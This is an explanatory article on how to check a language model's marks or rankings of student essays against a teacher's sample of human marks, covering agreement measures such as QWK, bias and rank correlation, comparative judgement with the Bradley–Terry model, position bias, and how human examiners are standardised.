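# Checking AI rankings of student essays against a sample of human marks: how it works and what it misses

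## Order, level and agreement: what is being compared

Automated essay scoring is the marking of students' writing by computer. It began in the 1960s with Project Essay Grade, a program that used surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation to predict the marks human readers would give. Later systems, such as *e-rater* from the American testing organisation ETS, used richer features, but developers still had people mark a large set of essays and then fitted a statistical model to those marks. This usually took hundreds of marked essays on the exact question the students had answered, so the method was worthwhile only for large examinations.

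Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can mark essays without first being fitted to human marks. A teacher can give one an essay and a rubric (the written description of what earns each mark) and get a mark back in moments. But nothing ties that mark to the teacher's own standard. A program fitted to human marks starts out on the human scale, whereas a language model working only from the rubric may use the numbers 1 to 6 quite differently from the person who wrote it. The teacher therefore checks a sample of the marks, since marking every essay by hand would defeat the purpose of using the model.

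### The workflow

The model first processes every essay in the set and returns either a mark for each or a rank order, which is a list from weakest to strongest without marks. The teacher then marks some of the same essays. These human reference marks are the standard for judging the machine, though an imperfect one, since people make errors too. Based on a comparison of the human and machine marks for the essays that have both, the teacher accepts the machine's marks for the whole set, adjusts them, or discards them and marks every essay by hand. Adjusting the marks is one form of calibration, which means using human-marked essays to bring a machine's output into line with a human standard. Another is rewriting the model's instructions based on those essays.

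Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, recommend much the same routine to schools. A model marks every essay, and teachers mark a few dozen per question. A simple formula fitted to the essays teachers marked corrects the model's marks on the rest, and a person rechecks any essay scored at the top or bottom of the scale. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes a similar division of work for university mathematics exams, in which the model proposes marks and the instructor remains responsible for them.

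A teacher with 150 essays to grade on a scale from 1 to 6 might mark 30, chosen at random, and let the machine mark the other 120, with or without adjusting its marks. FutureEd's *Can Artificial Intelligence Grade Student Essays?* puts an efficient high school teacher's pace at 20 minutes an essay. At that pace, marking all 150 takes 50 hours and marking 30 takes ten. Machine marking for a set of this size costs between two cents and a little over a dollar, at the list prices that Rangel and Davalos collected for 11 models. The teacher's time is the scarce resource, and the value of those ten hours depends on what comparing the teacher's marks with the machine's can reveal.

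### Order, level and the quality being judged

The machine's marks can be wrong in three ways. The order may be wrong, with weaker essays ranked above stronger ones. The level may be wrong even when the order is right, because the marks are too high, too low or too close together. Or the marks may measure the wrong quality, such as fluency in a history assignment meant to test the use of evidence.

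In practice, models can order essays about equally well and still differ widely in the level of their marks. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The correlations between the models' marks and the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, which gave little basis for choosing one model over another. But Llama 3.3 marked 30 points above the human marks on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. On a second collection of essays, in English, the average marks of two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. None of the 12 is among today's leading models, but correlation can miss a difference in level for any model, because it does not change when every mark moves by the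 same amount.

AI marks can also match the overall level of human marks but get the order wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that when models marking 55 physics essays were given example scripts, their marks moved much closer to the human distribution. Their rank correlation with the human marks stayed at roughly 0.1, barely better than a random order. A class average computed from those marks would have looked reasonable, even though individual students' marks were close to random. The human marks were themselves a very unreliable guide to the essays' order, so the low correlation is partly due to the essay format.

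Agreement statistics do little to show whether marks reflect the quality of the essays. If the teacher and the machine both give high marks to long, confident essays regardless of whether the evidence supports the claim, their marks can agree perfectly. Detecting this requires examining the rubric and the essays, or comparing the marks with an independent measure of what the assignment was supposed to teach.

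In AI research, "calibration" also commonly describes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are correct. Calibrated confidence does not make the marks accurate. A model that assigns every mark a 40% probability of matching the teacher's, and matches the teacher on 40% of the essays, is perfectly calibrated even if it places the other 60% two marks too high.

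### The measures

Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same mark from the human and the machine. Adjacent agreement, or agreement within one mark, also counts essays where the two marks differ by one.

Rank correlation measures only how closely two sets of marks agree on the order of the essays. The usual version, Spearman's, replaces each mark with its position in the list, gives tied essays the average of the positions they share, and correlates the two sets of positions. The result is 1 when the orders are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation uses the marks themselves. It reaches 1 when one set plotted against the other forms a rising straight line, even if one set is consistently higher.

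Bias is the average of machine mark minus human mark, so a positive figure means that the machine marks higher on average. Its direction varies from model to model. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that some models marked consistently above the human average and others below it. Among the 18 open-weight models (ones whose files anyone may download and run) that Rangel and Davalos compared, bias ranged from −0.49 to +0.28 of a mark. A small set of human-marked essays is often enough to reveal bias, so *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) recommends correcting it before trying anything more elaborate. But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. Kimi K2.6, one of the models Rangel and Davalos compared, had a bias of only −0.01 even though it marked weak essays too high and strong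 ones too low.

Research papers most often report quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, which responds to order and level together:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{actual}}}{D_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

$$D_{\text{actual}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n}(h_e-m_e)^2 \qquad D_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{e=1}^{n}\sum_{f=1}^{n}(h_e-m_f)^2$$

Here n is the number of essays, and h<sub>e</sub> and m<sub>e</sub> are the human and machine marks for essay e. D<sub>actual</sub> is the average squared gap between the two marks of the same essay. D<sub>shuffled</sub> is the average squared gap across all pairings of a human mark with a machine mark, whichever essays they belong to. It is the average to expect if the machine's marks were assigned to the essays at random. Because the gaps are squared, a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one, and a gap of five counts 25 times as much.

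Research papers usually write the formula with a table of counts for each pair of marks, and divide every squared gap by the largest squared gap the scale allows. That divisor cancels, so the result is the same. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement no better than with shuffled marks gives 0, and worse agreement gives a negative number.

### Two machines with the same kappa

Suppose a teacher and two machines mark the same ten essays.

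| Marker | Marks for the ten essays |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Machine A | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 |
| Machine B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |

Machine A gives every essay one mark too many, so its average squared gap is 1. Shuffling its marks among the essays would raise the gap to 3.1, so QWK is 1 − 1/3.1, or 0.68. Machine B matches the human mark on six essays, but is one mark too high on the two weakest and one too low on the two strongest, so its average squared gap is 0.4. Shuffling would raise this only to 1.3, because all its marks are 3s and 4s. Its QWK is 1 − 0.4/1.3, or 0.69.

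| Measure | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 60% |
| Agreement within one mark | 100% | 100% |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Bias | +1 | 0 |
| QWK | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| QWK after subtracting the bias | 1.00 | 0.69 |

A is the better machine, even though the two have nearly equal QWK and B has much higher exact agreement. Subtracting one from each of A's marks makes them match the teacher's on all ten essays. Subtraction doesn't help B, whose bias is already zero. B gave the same mark to essays the teacher placed at 2 and at 3, and did the same with those at 4 and at 5. Any rule for changing B's 3s must treat all five of those essays alike, because the marks contain no information that would separate them.

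An approximation in Uto (2026), *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows where the two losses come from. It splits QWK into a correlation and a factor for differences in level and spread:

$$\text{QWK} \approx r \times \frac{2\,s_h\,s_m}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + (\bar{h}-\bar{m})^2}$$

Here r is the ordinary correlation, s<sub>h</sub> and s<sub>m</sub> are the standard deviations of the human and machine marks, and the bars denote their means. The factor equals 1 only when both mean and spread match. The product is 1.00 × 0.68 for machine A and 0.88 × 0.79 for machine B. The approximation is exact in this small case. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that one can reset the mean and spread of a machine's marks afterwards, but not their correlation with the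 human ones. Machine A's correlation is already 1.00, so its entire shortfall comes from differences in mean and spread, which can be corrected.

Stretching B's marks by changing every 3 to a 2 and every 4 to a 5 raises its QWK from 0.69 to 0.82, the highest that any relabelling in whole marks can reach. But exact agreement falls from six essays to four, so a teacher who chose the adjustment by QWK alone would record an improvement while giving two more students the wrong mark.

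### Why agreement within one mark looks so good

Both machines scored 100% for agreement within one mark, though one gave every essay the wrong mark. This measure makes a machine look especially accurate when most essays deserve a middling mark, as they generally do. In the sample of 1,000 American school essays that Rangel and Davalos used, 85% had human marks of 2, 3 or 4. A set of 150 essays with the same distribution would contain about twelve 1s, forty 2s, fifty-six 3s, thirty-one 4s, nine 5s and two 6s.

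A machine that ignored the essays and gave every one a 3 would be within one mark of the teacher on 127 of the 150 (85%) and match the teacher exactly on 56 (37%), with a negligible bias of +0.06. Its QWK would be 0, because QWK measures agreement beyond what would be expected if the machine's marks were shuffled among the essays, and shuffling identical marks changes nothing.

The results for real models look less impressive against that baseline. The 18 open-weight models came within one mark of the human on 82% to 95% of essays and matched exactly on 36% to 49%. Giving every essay a 3 would have scored slightly better than the low end of both ranges. FutureEd's article therefore advises schools to ask sellers of marking software for both the rate of exact agreement and the rate within one mark.

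### How often human markers agree

Trained people marking on a six-mark scale give an essay the same mark about half the time, according to *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?*, a 2024 study by Tamara Tate of the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues. One of the study's three collections contained history essays by secondary students from a field trial. Eighteen markers, mostly teachers and graduate students, trained for three hours, and two of them marked each essay. The original report on the trial gave exact agreement as 51% and agreement within one mark as 92%. Tate's tables give a similar figure for exact agreement, 49%, but only 74% for agreement within one mark, and the paper does not explain the difference.

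The discrepancy matters because the paper concludes that ChatGPT did better than people at coming within one mark. ChatGPT came within one mark on 76% of the history essays, and on 83% and 89% of the essays in the other two collections. Its result on the history essays is slightly better than the human rate if that rate is 74%, but clearly worse if it is 92%. The rates of exact agreement are less open to dispute. ChatGPT matched the human mark on 20%, 19% and 42% of essays. Part of the gap between collections may be an artefact, because the human mark in the two with the low figures was an average across several markers, and a whole-number mark can never equal an average such as 3.5. The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

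Agreement between human markers, measured by QWK, depends heavily on the essays and the markers' training. Uto found values from 0.63 to 0.85, averaging 0.75, for the eight essay questions of ASAP, a collection from a 2012 competition that researchers still use as a standard test. For ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English with separate marks for features such as grammar and cohesion, the average was 0.50. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) reports 0.87 between two certified examiners, but on only 30 scripts by students of Chinese. Seven models marked the same scripts, and their agreement with individual examiners ranged from 0.44 to 0.90.

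A model can agree with an examiner better than a second examiner does, and Uto's paper explains why. Each examiner's mark contains some error, so both errors affect the agreement between two examiners. A machine that reproduced the average judgement of a large panel would add no error of its own, leaving only the examiner's. If two markers' errors are independent and their QWK is about 0.75, the highest QWK such a machine could achieve against one of them is roughly the square root of that, 0.87. For the teacher with 30 marked essays, this means that even a perfect machine could not reach a QWK of 1, and that the agreement between two colleagues is a reference point but not an upper limit.

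### Sixty-five studies of models and human markers

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 that compared a language model's marks with human ones. It uses QWK for 38 of the studies, correlation for 22 and other measures for the remaining five. QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 and correlations from 0.05 to 0.91. Most studies reported a QWK above 0.30, and many of the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.80. Correlations tend to be higher because they ignore differences in the level of the marks.

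The results range from useless to near perfect. Li and colleagues did not compute an average, which would have mixed quantities that are not comparable. They give several reasons for the spread. The studies covered primary pupils and undergraduates, first-language and second-language writers, language exercises and physics essays. They used different models with different instructions, some of which included a detailed rubric or example essays. Some papers reported only their best result, while others reported an average or the full range over dozens of attempts. Some of the human marks were also probably poor, in which case low agreement is weak evidence about how well the model marks.

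Results could vary as much within a single study as between studies. One of the 65 studies reported QWK values from 0.03 to 0.59 across its combinations of model, instructions and essay collection. Another found correlations from 0.05 to 0.83, depending on the model. A published figure is therefore a weak guide to the agreement a teacher will get with a given model and assignment. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and its full title calls that agreement "specific to model, prompt and institution". This variation is the strongest argument for the local sample of 30.

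The synthesis also covers older models, most often GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Results for newer models are mixed. The 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested in 2026 had QWK values from 0.27 to 0.60, with a median of 0.48, when given only the rubric and no example essays. On the first 50 essays of the sample, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.73. Both are close to the agreement between two human markers on this collection (0.745), but 50 essays are too few for a precise estimate of either model's agreement.

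### The 0.70 threshold

Many of these papers treat a QWK of 0.70 as the minimum acceptable agreement. The convention goes back to Williamson, Xi and Breyer's (2012) *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, which gives guidelines for using automated marks alongside human ones in high-stakes tests. Casabianca and colleagues explain that 0.70 was chosen because a correlation of that size means the machine's marks account for about half of the variance in the human marks (0.70 squared is 0.49). The choice of half is itself a convention, and squaring gives the share of variance only for a correlation, whereas QWK also depends on the level and spread of the marks. The guidelines set two further conditions that later users often leave out. Agreement between machine and human should be less than 0.10 below agreement between two humans, and the average machine and human marks should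 differ by less than 0.15 of a standard deviation.

The condition on averages is needed because a QWK of 0.70 does not guarantee that the marks are at the right level. By the QWK formula, a machine that orders the essays perfectly but gives each of them one mark too many will reach 0.70 whenever the standard deviation of the teacher's marks exceeds about 1.08. The human marks for the history essays in Tate's study had a standard deviation of 1.25. On essays with that spread, leaving aside the few already at 6, the machine would pass the 0.70 threshold with about 0.76 despite giving every student the wrong mark.

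The QWK threshold does not correspond to any fixed number of correct marks. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena construct a case in which two markers agree exactly on more than 99% of 1,000 essays but have a QWK of only 0.49. Nearly all the essays got the same mark, so shuffling the marks would have produced almost as much agreement. They also took a scoring program that was right on 66% of essays, with a QWK of 0.77, and altered the table of results so that more of the agreement fell on a single mark. The program was still right on 66% of essays, but its QWK dropped to 0.60, which is below the threshold.

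QWK also depends on the marking scale. When Doewes and colleagues added two human readers' marks together instead of averaging them, one program's QWK on the same essays rose from 0.66 to 0.74, crossing the 0.70 threshold, although the readers' marks had not changed. A teacher who moves from a 6-mark to a 12-mark scale therefore cannot assume that 0.70 indicates the same level of agreement.

A machine can agree closely with the available human marks and still be poor at predicting what a larger group of markers would have said. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference between the average machine and human marks. Yet the machine's squared error in predicting the markers' long-run average was only a quarter lower than if every answer had been given the mean mark. The researchers do not say what caused this.

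Williamson and his co-authors treat agreement with human marks as only one of five kinds of evidence in their framework. The others are whether what the system can score fits the purpose of the test, how its marks relate to independent measures, whether the marks are consistent across different tasks and versions of the test, and what the consequences are for students as a whole and for groups among them. Thirty essays marked by one teacher on one assignment mainly provide evidence about agreement.

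## How a model puts essays in order

A language model can rank essays by marking or by comparing them. In marking, it reads each essay alone and gives it a mark, and a program sorts the essays by mark. In comparing, it reads two essays at a time and picks the better one, and a program uses many such choices to place the essays on a scale. Assessment researchers call the second method comparative judgement.

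Sorting by mark takes only one request per essay, but on a six-mark scale it leaves many ties. If the model's marks followed the distribution given earlier for the 150 essays, about 26% of all pairs would be tied. If the model gave half the essays a 3 and the other half a 4, about half of all pairs would be tied. Asking for marks out of 100 breaks ties only if the model uses the extra marks consistently, instead of giving dozens of essays a 75. Averaging several marks for each essay also breaks ties, but it takes more requests.

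### From comparisons to a scale

Comparative judgement is much older than language models. The psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested in 1927 that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they judge one in isolation, and he worked out how to build a scale from comparisons. Later versions use a simpler formula published by Bradley and Terry in 1952 and closely related to the work of the statistician Georg Rasch, as Holmes, Black and Morin recount in *Rank ordering versus marking*, a study for England's exam regulator, Ofqual. Each essay has a scale value, written θ, and the chance that essay A beats essay B depends only on the difference between their values:

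$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

When the values are equal, the chance is 50%. When A is 1 higher, e<sup>−1</sup> is 0.37, so the chance is 1/1.37, or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every value does not change these chances, so the scale has no natural zero, and an essay's value does not show what mark it deserves.

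Suppose judges compare essay A with B, B with C, and C with D, four times each. In each pair, the first essay wins three times.

| Essay | Comparisons won | Share won | Scale value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1.65 |
| B | 4 of 8 | 50% | 0.55 |
| C | 4 of 8 | 50% | −0.55 |
| D | 1 of 4 | 25% | −1.65 |

The program finds the values that make the observed results most probable. Winning three times out of four means odds of 3 to 1, which corresponds to a difference of ln 3, or 1.10. Placing neighbouring essays 1.10 apart and centring the scale on zero gives the values in the last column. They imply that A would beat C 90% of the time, although nobody compared those two essays.

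Counting wins would tie B with C, even though B usually beat C. The formula also accounts for their other opponents, which were the strongest essay for B and the weakest for C. Its advantage over counting wins shrinks as more pairs are compared. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment by Liusie and colleagues in which the two methods performed almost identically when a language model had judged every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model did slightly better when only some pairs had been judged.

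In real results, judges usually contradict one another, so no set of values fits every result exactly, and the program picks the values that fit best overall. An essay that wins all its comparisons needs special treatment, because the formula alone would raise its value without limit.

### How many comparisons it takes

Putting essays in a good order takes far fewer comparisons than there are possible pairs. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) had 15 experienced markers compare 150 English essays, which form 11,175 possible pairs. The essays came from GCSEs, the exams students in England take at about 16. Walland and Benton then recomputed the scale from smaller and smaller parts of the data. To check the order independently, they correlated it with each student's mark on a similar essay in another exam.

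| Comparisons per essay | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay mark | Marker hours for 150 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 18 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 27 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 46 |
| 14 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 64 |
| 18.67 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 85 |

Each comparison counts towards two essays, so ten per essay means 750 comparisons. Beyond that point the reliability figure kept rising, but the order became only slightly better at predicting the other mark. Holmes and colleagues found that about five comparisons per answer were enough to match double marking on one history question, though with so few the statistical model was close to breaking down. A program can also need fewer comparisons if it chooses which essays to pair. *Rendering transparency to ranking in educational assessment via Bayesian comparative judgement* (Gray, Lindsay and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that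 always picks the pair whose result is most uncertain.

Using a model to compare essays costs money instead of taking up markers' time, and prices have fallen. No More Marking, a British company that runs comparative judgement for schools, says in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that cheaper models, more than better ones, have made it practical to judge each piece of writing many times. But extra comparisons by the same model reduce only its random errors and would not remove a consistent bias, such as one towards ornate prose.

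### Why the order of presentation matters

A model's choice can depend on which essay it reads first. Shi, Ma and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges*, measured this position bias in 15 models, using more than 150,000 judgements. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, had five models judge pairs of student essays in both orders. Reversing the order changed 10% of GPT-4o's verdicts on American school essays and 17% on essays by learners of English. For the small model Mistral-7B, the figures were 43% and 51%, close to the 50% that random choices would give.

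To correct for position bias, they asked the model about each pair twice, with the essays swapped the second time, and counted the pair as a tie unless the two verdicts agreed. This improved agreement with human marks only slightly. The largest gain in QWK was 0.026, for Mistral-7B, and in three of ten cases QWK fell a little. The gains were small probably because the essays were already in random order, so each essay gained from its position about as often as it lost. Position bias then acts mostly as noise, which averages out over many comparisons. Swapping matters more when each essay appears in only a few comparisons, and most when a program always puts the same essays first.

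Newer models still show the bias. Blockchain News' *LLM judge bias exposed* (2026) describes a benchmark by the AI researcher Lech Mazur in which the median model reversed 45% of its decisive verdicts when the order of the stories was switched, and GPT-5.4 reversed 66%. The benchmark included edited versions of stories, which may well be harder to tell apart than two students' essays. A teacher can measure the rate for a particular model and assignment by running a few dozen pairs in both orders.

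### What a high reliability figure shows

Programs for comparative judgement usually report a figure called scale separation reliability. It estimates how much of the variation in the scale values reflects real differences between essays, as these judges see them, and how much is estimation error:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of scale values} - \text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of scale values}}$$

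The error is the statistical uncertainty in each essay's value, which shrinks with more comparisons. A figure near 1 suggests that similar judges, comparing the same essays again, would produce nearly the same order. It is not evidence that they are rewarding the right things. Christodoulou (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, gives the extreme case of an AI judge that measures only essay length. Its order would be highly reproducible but a poor guide to the quality of the writing. Models that compare answers do tend to favour longer ones, according to the research reviewed in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026).

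The reliability figure can also overstate consistency. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), looked at 150 GCSE essays that two groups of examiners had compared. One group judged pairs that software chose based on earlier results, and its reliability was 0.97. The other group judged random pairs, and its reliability was 0.72. Yet the order from random pairs better predicted the students' other English results. Benton and Gallacher conclude that choosing pairs adaptively inflates the figure.

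Christodoulou, No More Marking's director of education, reports that AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do and typically produce higher reliability. Some of that consistency may be real precision, but copies of one model also share its preferences, and the reliability formula counts a shared preference as a real difference between essays.

### No More Marking's system

No More Marking used human comparative judgement for years before it turned to AI. It first had language models mark essays one at a time, but reports that they made baffling errors, so it switched to comparisons. By default, AI judges make 90% of the decisions and teachers make 10%. There are ten decisions for every essay in the set, so for the set of 150, AI makes 1,350 decisions and the teacher makes 150. Each decision compares two essays, so each essay appears in about 20 comparisons, 18 by AI and two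 by the teacher.

No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* explains that the AI comparisons produce a scaled score for each essay. The company checks these scores against human decisions by counting how often the essay a teacher preferred has the higher score. When the two disagree, a larger gap between the essays' scores means a more serious disagreement.

It is less clear how closely teachers read the essays. The company says on its website that each decision takes 27 to 34 seconds, so 150 would take 68 to 85 minutes. Walland and Benton's markers averaged 3.65 minutes per pair. At that pace, 150 decisions would take about nine hours, only slightly less than the ten hours needed to mark 30 essays. Benton and Gallacher timed comparisons at 3.5 minutes for two essays of about 500 words each, which is close to a normal reading speed. Reading both essays in 30 seconds would require a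 speed of 2,000 words a minute. Younger students write less and teachers may already know the work, but an essay that has been "seen twice" may not have been read twice.

No More Marking's *An AI marking case study* describes a teacher who used the system for a class of 26. She made 26 decisions in under 20 minutes, and the combined scale had a reliability of 0.88. But she agreed with the AI on only 16 of the 26 decisions (62%), when guessing would have given about 13. The company attributes this to the narrow range of ability in the class, and adds that most of the disagreements were small and that the teacher was happy with the scores. Similar essays would produce more disagreement, but they would also tend to lower the reliability, because there is less real variation to detect. The reliability of 0.88 suggests that the AI judges were finding consistent differences between these essays,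 and 26 decisions are too few to show whether the teacher saw the same ones.

### What 83% agreement means

The largest published test, in No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, covers about 70,000 pieces of writing by students aged roughly 11 to 14 from 177 UK secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 decisions, and the AI agreed with 83% of them. Christodoulou says two people agree about 85% of the time on creative writing.

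The AI's scores run from about 300 to 700. In half of the 22,913 disagreements, the two essays were no more than 15 points apart, and in 90% they were no more than 45 points apart. In 324 cases, or 0.24% of all the human decisions, the essay the teacher rejected scored more than 80 points higher than the one the teacher chose. No More Marking attributes the largest disagreements to human error.

An 83% agreement on pairs and a QWK of 0.83 measure different things. Guessing gives 50% agreement on pairs and a QWK of 0. Rescaling the 83% so that guessing scores 0 gives 0.66, but this is still not a QWK. Agreement on pairs does not depend on the level of the marks. Machine A in the earlier ten-essay example put every pair in the right order, yet its QWK was only 0.68.

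Agreement also depends on how far apart the paired essays are on the scale. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even a machine that ranked essays by their true scale values would be expected to match only 55% of human decisions on pairs 0.2 apart, 73% on pairs 1 apart and 95% on pairs 3 apart. So the same machine can look mediocre in a class of similar students and excellent in a national sample. It is hard to interpret the percentage without knowing how spread out the essays are or how often people agree on the same pairs.

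Disagreements should therefore occur between essays with close scores. No More Marking gives the example of two essays with scores of 643 and 644, where a teacher who prefers the lower-scored one barely contradicts the AI. In an earlier trial with 5,251 students, the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions, and disagreements were most common where the scores were close, according to the Schools Week article *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment*.

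The counts from the larger test allow a rough estimate of how steeply disagreement falls as the gap between two essays' scores widens. No More Marking gives the standard deviation of its scores as about 40 points. If the scores followed a bell curve with that spread and the pairs were random, about 21% of pairs would be within 15 points of each other and about 16% would be more than 80 points apart. Teachers would then have disagreed with the AI on roughly 41% of the closest pairs, not far from the 50% expected by chance, and on about 1.5% of the widest. If schools compared only their own students' work, wide gaps were probably rarer and the 1.5% figure is probably too low. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if the AI and the teachers largely agreed about quality and differed mainly on essays of similar quality.

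### Does comparing beat marking one by one?

No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* argues that both people and language models are much better at comparing than at giving absolute marks. The company demonstrates this with shades of purple, which most people can put in order but cannot match reliably to a numbered scale. Comparing also removes the need for a steady standard, because a judge who becomes harsher partway through marking is harsher on both essays in a pair.

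Shibata and Miyamura's results seem to support the claim as it applies to models. They compared their pairwise method with direct marking from a rubric, and with a more elaborate version in which the model scores several traits separately and combines the scores.

| Model and essay collection | Direct mark | Trait by trait | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, American school essays | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
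| Llama-3.1-8B, American school essays | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, learners of English | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, learners of English | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, learners of English | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The figures are average QWKs. Pairwise judging had the higher average in nine of the ten combinations of model and collection. The exception is the last row, where Mistral-7B was also at its most sensitive to presentation order. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

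These gains do not all come from better ordering. The pairwise method stretched its scores to fill the whole mark range, which can raise QWK by itself, and direct marks often do not fill the range. The pairwise method also used far more judgements, with 5,000 pairs each judged twice, whereas direct marking judged each essay on its own. It also modified the Bradley–Terry model by using a small neural network to estimate each essay's value from a numerical summary of its text, so that comparisons involving one essay could improve the estimates for similar essays. This version beat plain Bradley–Terry at every number of comparisons tested, and did well with as few as 50. Fifty pairs can include at most 100 essays, and most of the school essay sets had more than 150, so much of the order in those cases must have come from the texts rather than from direct comparisons.

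Benton and Gallacher tried to separate the effect of comparing essays from the effect of collecting more human judgements. Seventeen examiners had marked each of their 150 essays, and 16 other examiners had compared the essays in random pairs, about 13 times per essay. Benton and Gallacher then rebuilt the comparisons from the marks. For each pair a judge had compared, they recorded the essay that one of the markers had given the higher mark as the winner, breaking ties at random. They then checked how well each method's order matched the students' results in English coursework and in English literature.

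| Method | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature | Examiner minutes per essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 0.48 | 0.54 | 7 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker's average and spread | 0.51 | 0.58 | 7 |
| Average of two marks | 0.56 | 0.62 | 14 |
| Real comparisons | 0.57 | 0.61 | 23.5 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 0.56 | 0.65 | 94 |
| Average of 17 marks | 0.66 | 0.74 | 119 |

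Comparing essays in pairs worked better than giving each essay a single mark, but comparisons reconstructed from marks did about as well as real ones. The advantage came from statistically combining many judgements of each essay, not from examiners judging better when they saw two essays side by side. Giving each essay two ordinary marks worked about as well and took less time.

Walland and Benton's newer study supports this. Markers gave each essay a quick level for content and another for technical accuracy, without deciding on an exact mark. The average of three markers' levels predicted the other essay mark as well as ten comparisons per essay did (0.71), and took 23 hours instead of 46 for 150 essays. The two methods used different essays, and the differences in prediction between them were not statistically significant. Holmes and colleagues were more favourable to comparing, and estimated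 that it could match double marking in less than half the time. Their estimate assumed that marking takes about as long as ranking, and it relied on the minimum number of comparisons.

The human result does not transfer directly to language models. Multiple judgements help examiners partly because they combine different people, whose differences in severity and taste partly cancel out. Repeated requests to one model lack this variety. Benton and Gallacher point out that turning a single marker's marks into comparisons would only reproduce that marker's original order. Similarly, if a model's choices between essays followed the marks it would have given them, comparing would do little more than break ties.

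With other kinds of text, comparing is not reliably better than scoring each text separately. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, reports that in one test GPT-5.4 came closer to practising attorneys' ordering of answers when it compared them than when it scored them against a rubric. The survey also cites a study of US law exams in which comparing answers using the rubric only equalled rubric marking. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged 136 pairs of written feedback on essays. It agreed with experts on 79% of pairs when it compared the two directly, and on 92% when it checked each against a detailed list of rubric items. A detailed rubric may therefore matter more than whether the model sees one text or two.

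A fair test would give both methods the same model, rubric and number of requests, and compare only the resulting orders. A teacher with 150 essays can run one. Averaging ten marks per essay takes 1,500 requests, which matches the number of decisions in No More Marking's design for 150 essays. The teacher's 30 marked essays form 435 pairs, of which roughly 320 would have different marks. The better method for this assignment is the one that puts more of those pairs in the teacher's order. Each essay appears in many pairs, so the pairs carry much less information than 320 separate judgements, and a small difference between the methods could easily be chance.

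## Fitting the rubric to the teacher's standard

A model applies its own reading of the rubric when it marks or compares essays. Revising the model's instructions, called the prompt, before it marks the whole set can bring that reading closer to the teacher's. Exam boards do much the same with human markers.

### How examiners learn a standard

Ofqual's *Online standardisation of assessors* (2020) describes how examiners in England practise on answers that a senior examiner has already marked. They first read the mark scheme and some real answers, without seeing the marks. They then mark practice answers, and after each one they see the senior examiner's mark and a written explanation of it. Finally, they mark a separate set of answers, and may start live marking only if their marks match the senior examiner's or fall within an agreed tolerance, the gap the board accepts as ordinary difference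 of opinion. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that most boards continue to check examiners during live marking by mixing in answers with agreed marks at random on screen, and may stop an examiner who marks one of them very differently.

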